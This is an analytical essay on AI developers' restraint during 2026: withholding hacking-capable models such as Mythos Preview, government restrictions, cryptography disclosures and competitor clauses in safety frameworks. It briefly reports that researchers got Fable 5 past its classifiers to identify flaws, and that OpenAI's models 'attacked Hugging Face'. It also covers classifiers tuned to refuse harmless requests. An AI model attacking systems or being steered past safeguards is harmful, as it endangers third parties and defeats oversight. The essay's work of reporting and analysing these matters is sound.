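Google had an unusually direct way to act because it runs one of the two main app stores. On 9 January three Democratic senators asked Google and Apple to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk fixed the problem. Both companies' rules forbid apps that spread such material, but neither company removed X or Grok that month. Doing so would have carried a legal risk, particularly for Google, because it would have shut out a direct competitor. xAI and X had already sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that Apple's store favoured ChatGPT over Grok.

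xAI kept its government business despite the scandal. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks.

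## Models and findings held back because of hacking risk

A developer can also refuse to sell a model to most customers, regardless of how they plan to use it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that only selected organisations would get access. No law or agreement required Anthropic to limit access, and it had no assurance that OpenAI or Google would hold back a similar model.

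### Who received Mythos Preview

The selected organisations joined Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers could use them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Nvidia and three companies that develop their own AI models (Google, Microsoft and Amazon). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

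Anthropic offered the participants a combined total of up to $100 million in free usage. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

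Anthropic had practical reasons to include Google, so the choice was less generous than it looks. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run browsers, operating systems and cloud services that attackers want to break into, and Anthropic could not have protected many people without them. All three also sell access to Claude through their clouds, and they sold access to Mythos Preview the same way. OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which had no such ties to Anthropic in April, were not launch partners.

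### What Anthropic gave up

The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stricter classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

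Anthropic's announcements don't include an estimate of the sales it lost in those nine weeks. The loss was less than Mythos Preview could have earned, because customers without access could still buy Claude Opus. The $100 million of free usage was small by comparison, equal to about two and a half days of Anthropic's rent for the Colossus 1 data centre.

Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait. It seems to have been short of computing power that spring, so it might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone. The restriction kept competitors from training on the model's answers, and the announcement made Anthropic look responsible and ahead of its rivals. Holding the model back was still a sacrifice, but probably a much smaller one than Anthropic risked when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February.

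On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 a week later. The statement and the release are consistent if the safeguards were nearly finished, and Anthropic says it had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. But OpenAI was catching up, and Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing the same month, so commercial pressure may have hurried the release.

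Customers complained that Fable 5's safeguards made it refuse too much. As another safeguard, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

### How OpenAI and Google restricted their own models

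Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing a single source, that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies on the day of the Mythos announcement. OpenAI planned to use Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had introduced in February. Its restriction was therefore not a reply to Anthropic's. The two companies seem to have reached similar answers to the same problem independently, which is encouraging but isn't reciprocity.

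Google followed in July, three and a half months after Anthropic. The terms differed a good deal:

| Model | Restricted from | Who could use it | What everyone else could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 chosen organisations, with about 150 more invited in June | Claude Opus, which was clearly worse at hacking |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers | GPT-5.4, which refuses more security requests |
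| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5, about equally capable but more likely to refuse |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July | Governments and trusted partners | Ordinary Gemini models |

Anthropic kept its most capable model from the public. OpenAI mostly limited access to versions of its models that refuse fewer requests, while selling the underlying capability, with safeguards, to everyone. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company did not intend the restricted version to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5.

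That mattered because ordinary GPT-5.5 was also good at hacking. OpenAI released it in late April, little more than two weeks after the Mythos announcement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had completed it. Based on those results alone, OpenAI would have been selling to anyone roughly the same hacking ability that Anthropic was withholding.

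Anthropic's lead turned out to be larger. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. These figures are rough because each model had only ten attempts, but both results suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead.

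A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI objected in principle to hand-picking defenders, writing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to verify people's identities against clear criteria and admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A small hospital needs protection as much as a bank does but is far less likely to be chosen as a partner.

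The argument for a short list is that every extra user is another chance for the model to reach an attacker. As an invented example, suppose each approved organisation independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access. The chance of at least one leak is then about 0.5% with 50 organisations and about 39% with 5,000. Whether wider access is worth that risk depends on how many flaws the extra defenders would fix.

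In practice the two companies have moved towards each other. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools, and in October it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals. OpenAI became more restrictive in September. It judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" hacking threshold in its safety framework and limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. This time OpenAI withheld the capability itself as well as permission to use it.

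Google DeepMind (2026) similarly described its July restriction as a head start for defenders. But it built the model on Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models, so it was not holding back its most powerful system. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) points out that Google published no price, selection criteria or date for general release.

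A developer of open-weight models can't restrict a model in this way without giving up openness. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them with no safeguards against misuse. Anthropic restricted Mythos to try to get flaws fixed before then. The restriction didn't depend on every rival doing the same, so it is easier to sustain than a promise to stop building such models.

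### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

Some people suspected that the restriction was mainly good advertising. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Marcus quotes one sceptic who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The sceptic complained that Anthropic described a powerful model that outsiders couldn't test, and left it unclear how much human experts had helped. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had published an alarmed video about the model in April. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he responded to benchmark results that looked less impressive, and put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50".

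In June the research organisation Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find. Its paper, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. Discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploitation means working out how to use a known weakness to make the software do something it shouldn't. An attacker usually needs both.

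Epoch AI's analysis supports Anthropic's claims about exploitation. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI attributes some of the scepticism to several early comparisons that used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and to others that used tests on which both models had nearly reached the maximum score.

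The evidence on discovery is much less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the companies were also spending far more on the search. If a team finds one flaw for every $1,000 it spends, it will find three times as many by tripling its budget, even with the same model. Epoch AI couldn't separate the effect of the extra spending from that of the models.

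The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model found more than the earlier tools had. But curl is close to the hardest test anyone could have chosen, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered.

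Anthropic's claim of a leap in both skills was stronger than the public evidence for one of them, but the danger was real. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up over earlier models, and AISI has no financial reason to exaggerate. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's general release, which some critics raised as a reason to doubt the danger, shows little about what Mythos Preview would have done without safeguards. GPT-5.5 was weaker at exploitation and was released with safeguards.

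The publicity makes the restriction weaker evidence of self-sacrifice, because Anthropic may have gained customers from the announcement. Nobody outside the company can compare any gain with the sales it lost.

### Restrictions that the government imposed or requested

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a US government order under export-control law that forbade any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

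The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that GPT-5.5, its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. It argued that recalling models for such narrow failures would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone. Anthropic was defending its own product, but rivals could check its comparison with other models.

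Amazon develops its own AI models, but it was also a Glasswing partner and a large shareholder in Anthropic. Even so, its test of Fable 5 contributed to taking the model off the market for almost three weeks. Ehsan had pointed to the risk that a rival's findings might be used in court, but in this case a government department responded within days.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company had first agreed to security commitments. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It also promised government testers earlier access to major new models, staff to help them and computing power for their research.

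The episode also led Anthropic to begin working with its rivals Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale that the Frontier Model Forum released in November scores jailbreaks on the same four criteria as that draft.

On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. The government had asked for a limited launch and approved each participant. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its compliance as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's own assessment was that GPT-5.6 had not reached the "critical" threshold for hacking.

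OpenAI also made clear that it didn't want the arrangement to last, saying that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Altman told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it.

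Companies remain formally free to release what they like. An executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing and asked agencies to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. When journalists reported that the government had approved GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had forced its closest rival's best models off the market, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

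The withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 support the state-backed version of the claim, in which restraint needs a government behind it. They aren't evidence that developers restrain themselves, because Anthropic had no choice and OpenAI probably would have launched more widely if nobody had asked it to limit the launch. Anthropic asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", which is close to the assurance that Hobbes thought only a common power could give. In June it instead got a series of separate decisions, at least one of them based on evidence that Anthropic thought trivial.

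### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI models have also found flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the company published two such findings in July, after checking that neither affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer encryption. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical.

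On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, restricted access to the findings within their companies, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries.

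The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers and uses different mathematics. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and their most critical systems sooner. This is good evidence that they take the findings seriously, since replacing cryptography across a large company takes a lot of engineers' time.

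American officials had issued a warning three days earlier without naming the companies. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to the new standards, ahead of a 1 January deadline. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said jointly that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

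The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). If a spy copies an encrypted file today and learns to read it in 2030, a secret that had to last until 2040 is lost. Ordinary bank customers have much less to fear, because hardly anyone will care about today's payments in four years.

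In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were drawn into a public quarrel over who deserved credit for the Navier–Stokes result. Three months later, they shared credit for a discovery that may matter far more to the public. By withholding the dates, both also gave up any claim to have been first, and with it some of the glory that Hobbes listed among the causes of quarrel.

The rest of their restraint was easier, because publishing an attack on the internet's cryptography would have endangered both companies' own systems and customers and angered the government that regulates them. Officials helped decide the wording and timing of the announcement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes statements that the companies and the administration coordinated after a week of confusing warnings. The case therefore fits the state-backed version better than one in which rivals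 trust each other. The companies haven't said whether they showed each other their findings, so they may have cooperated only on the announcement.

Two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, so a third could probably do the same, even one that doesn't want to warn anybody. Anthropic and OpenAI make this point, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". Secrecy can therefore only give the people who run other systems time to change them, much as Project Glasswing gave time to fix software. They must prepare without knowing which algorithms are weak. The Rupture Brief objects that such knowledge is becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult.

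## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities in September 2026 because its safety framework, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, called for it. Some early frameworks included promises to stop at a certain level of danger, whatever competitors did. The companies wrote these promises themselves, as they had their old bans on military use, and several have since made them depend on how careful their rivals are.

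### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased models from theft, and help outsiders report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

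*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 indicators and checks the public record of all 16 companies against them. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, for a score of 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had had the least time to meet the commitments. The average was about 52.5%.

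The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. They averaged about 74%, and the other ten companies about 39%. Membership may have helped, but these are also the companies that journalists and regulators watch most closely. The scores depend on disclosure, so a company that guards its models well but publishes nothing about it gets the same score as one that doesn't guard them.

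The White House commitments rarely specified how much effort was enough. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more definite. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company planned to stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Keeping this promise could be very expensive for a company whose rivals ignored it.

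Four more companies signed later, but DeepSeek never did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Nine of the 20 had published conditions for halting deployment, and only eight had published conditions for halting development, the most demanding thing they had promised. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development. Mistral and Z.ai, both signatories, still had no framework in mid-2026.

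### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk, after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating was medium or below, and develop it further only if the rating was high or below. Neither rule mentioned competitors.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with a second version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now rates capabilities as High or Critical. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development". The new version also includes a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in one area of capability if five conditions hold:

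1. Another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability in that area, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
2. OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed this.
3. OpenAI judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It publicly acknowledges the change.
5. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

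The first condition covers a rival that develops or releases a dangerous system, although OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only one that "releases" it. The second condition narrows this somewhat, because it is difficult to confirm what safeguards a rival has put on a model that nobody outside the company can use.

Whether OpenAI can meet the third condition depends on how easily attackers can switch models. In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 dangerous requests a month. OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of the requests it receives, and a careless rival's stop 60%. If the attackers all use the rival, 400 requests get through, and OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to stop only 61% without increasing that number. But if half of them use OpenAI's model out of habit, weakening the safeguards that much would raise the number that get through from 225 to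 395.

This reasoning is weaker when the danger is a model causing harm without anyone asking it to. A rival's unsafe model does not make OpenAI's less likely to cause such harm, so the two risks add up. The third condition should then be very hard to meet.

The fifth condition prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each must keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But a single developer with no clause and weak safeguards could lead both to lower theirs to just above its own level. OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, though the fifth requires it to share evidence.

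In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. That baseline risk could influence a decision without OpenAI using the clause, in which case OpenAI would have no duty to announce it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post comparing the old and new versions, argues that the new one "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it doesn't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs.

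There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause, and in August 2026 it slowed its own work instead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had determined that Astra, then unreleased, posed a Critical hacking risk, and that it paused parts of its development work for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. (In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.) OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model.

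OpenAI's pause is evidence against the pure version of the war of all against all. The company stopped because its own rule required it to, although no rival had agreed to stop. But the pause lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue. It also had its own reasons to be careful, since its models had attacked Hugging Face the month before.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

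Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic lacked the required safeguards, it would first look for equally good temporary measures. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or even delete its trained parameters. It would also pause training of any comparable or stronger model until its security was adequate.

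A footnote in that version already contained an exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

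Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic promises in relation to competitors. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

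| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
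| A close competitor is careless | Nothing about delay |

The last row is not in the appendix but follows from the other rows. It describes the situation people worry about most. The second row is less likely to apply than it may seem, because one careless company is enough to rule it out. If Anthropic had five close competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of being able to make a strong case for safety, there would be only a 33% chance that all five could do so.

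Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter on another copy of the piece called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and thought the old text had clearly presented the policy as unconditional.

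Both have a point, because the old policy did contain the escape, but only as an exception in a footnote. Under that policy Anthropic had to pause unless it could identify a careless rival. Under the new one it has to delay only if it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. In those cases the default has changed from stopping to continuing.

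The new policy is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. If it goes ahead with something dangerous partly because rivals are doing the same, it has to explain how it compared itself with them, and both its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

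In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but does not change the promises in the appendix.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers took similar steps. This gives the company more freedom than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI, because Google DeepMind has no list of conditions to meet first.

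In its framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. Passages quoted by METR show that Meta set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta could arguably say that its own model doesn't uniquely enable it. A company can therefore make its promises depend on rivals through a definition, without writing a clause about competitors.

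### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic gives the fullest version of the argument for these changes. It says that the risk to the public depends on every developer, and that if one company pauses, its rivals will keep building and win its customers. Anthropic writes that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, so its pause would make the world more dangerous. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

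Continuing because rivals are expected to continue can be the right choice for each company and still lead to a bad result for all of them. In an invented example, two developers care only about keeping the risk of catastrophe low. The risk is 5% if both continue and 1% if both pause. If only one pauses, the risk is 6%, because the other pulls ahead and no careful developer is left at the frontier. A developer that expects the other to continue should therefore continue too, since 5% is lower than 6%. If both reason this way, the risk is 5% when it could have been 1%, even though neither developer was greedy.

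The usual objection to competitor clauses is that if every company's promise lapses when a rival is careless, and every company thinks some rival is careless, the promises bind nobody. They hold only while all the companies are already behaving well, which is when they are least needed.

In this example, though, a conditional promise can still help. Each developer would prefer to pause if it were sure the other would too, because 1% is better than 6%. A credible promise to match a careful rival could provide that assurance. Anthropic has promised to match careful competitors, but OpenAI's clause only describes when OpenAI may do less.

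Companies also want money, however. A developer might profit so much from continuing while its rival paused that it would continue even if it were certain the rival would keep its word. Someone would then have to enforce the promises, because assurance would not be enough. Competitor clauses could therefore help only if companies are more worried about one another's carelessness than interested in winning one another's customers.

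It is also uncertain whether pausing alone would raise the risk. The remaining developers might slow down with one fewer competitor, or a public pause might persuade a government to act. If the risk fell to 3% when one company paused, that company should pause whatever the other did. Anthropic's argument holds only if pausing alone raises the risk, which nobody has been able to test because no leading developer has paused for long.

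### Whether competition caused the changes

A company might loosen a commitment because it fears falling behind, because it now thinks the danger is smaller, or because it thinks the commitment was badly designed. These reasons would lead to different changes. A company that now sees less danger would probably raise particular thresholds or stop covering particular risks, and explain what it has learned, but it would have no reason to mention its rivals.

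One of OpenAI's changes in April 2025 was to stop tracking persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs, on the grounds that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions at the level of society. OpenAI may have been wrong about that, but competition isn't needed to explain the change. The competitor clause is different because its only purpose is to respond to rivals.

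Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for rewriting its safety commitments, and the company has never said that the danger has shrunk. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially for biological weapons. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

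The first reason is a good one for redrawing the thresholds, but it does not explain why a promise to delay should lapse when a competitor catches up. The best evidence on this is the appendix, where Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model if it has a clear lead. By its own account, then, its promise to delay depends on how close its rivals are. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, gave the same reason to Time magazine. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

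The new policy was not simply a concession to the Pentagon, although it took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and two days after the ultimatum Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at great risk to its business.

None of this shows whether Anthropic mainly feared a more dangerous world or lower sales. Its public reasons are all about danger, as one would expect. It would help to see any internal estimates of what a pause would cost, to know whether the people who approved the change had seen them, and to observe how the company acts if competition eases. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, when it seems to have been months ahead of its rivals at exploiting software flaws, which fits the idea that restraint is easier for a developer with a lead.

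There is much less evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. This shows that Google DeepMind's chief executive shares the worry, but not that the worry caused any particular change in the company's framework.

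### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded each company in each area and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute then averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0. The panel included Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, Robert Trager of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

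| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines, some by adding conditions about competitors. Reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". These four companies also have the highest scores. The lowest-scoring companies have mostly promised too little to have much to withdraw, so a low score does not mean that a company has broken its promises.

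The Institute also asked who inside each company could enforce a framework. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement.

The Institute is not a neutral judge. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and its president had criticised OpenAI's competitor clause. The Index gives companies credit for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, which the Institute also organised, calling for a ban on building superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it.

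This probably made little difference to the ranking, because those are only two of the ten indicators in one of six areas. If the indicators within each area had equal weight, and the areas did too, going from an F to an A on both would add only 0.13 to a company's overall score, while Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. The finding about pause pledges depends even less on the Institute's views, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, because anyone can compare their old and new texts. But whether a C is fair depends on how much safety one thinks a company owes the public, and a panel chosen by another publisher might have been more generous.

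Evidence collection ended two months before OpenAI's pause in August. The pause shows that a company can weaken a written pledge and later keep what remains of it. It doesn't refute the finding, since OpenAI had still added the clause.

### What the law now requires

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned part of the Seoul commitments into law. Large frontier developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, will also require a published framework. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. Signing is voluntary, but it is the main way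 for developers to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless it first takes further measures, with no exception for careless rivals. The risks covered include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it keeps its *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the competitor clause, for practices that go beyond the law.

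These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, because doing so may now be illegal, but they don't prevent it from writing a weaker one. If a company's framework allows it to loosen safeguards when rivals do, it can loosen them and still comply. The promise to stop, the most demanding part of what the companies signed in Seoul, remains almost as voluntary as it was in 2024.

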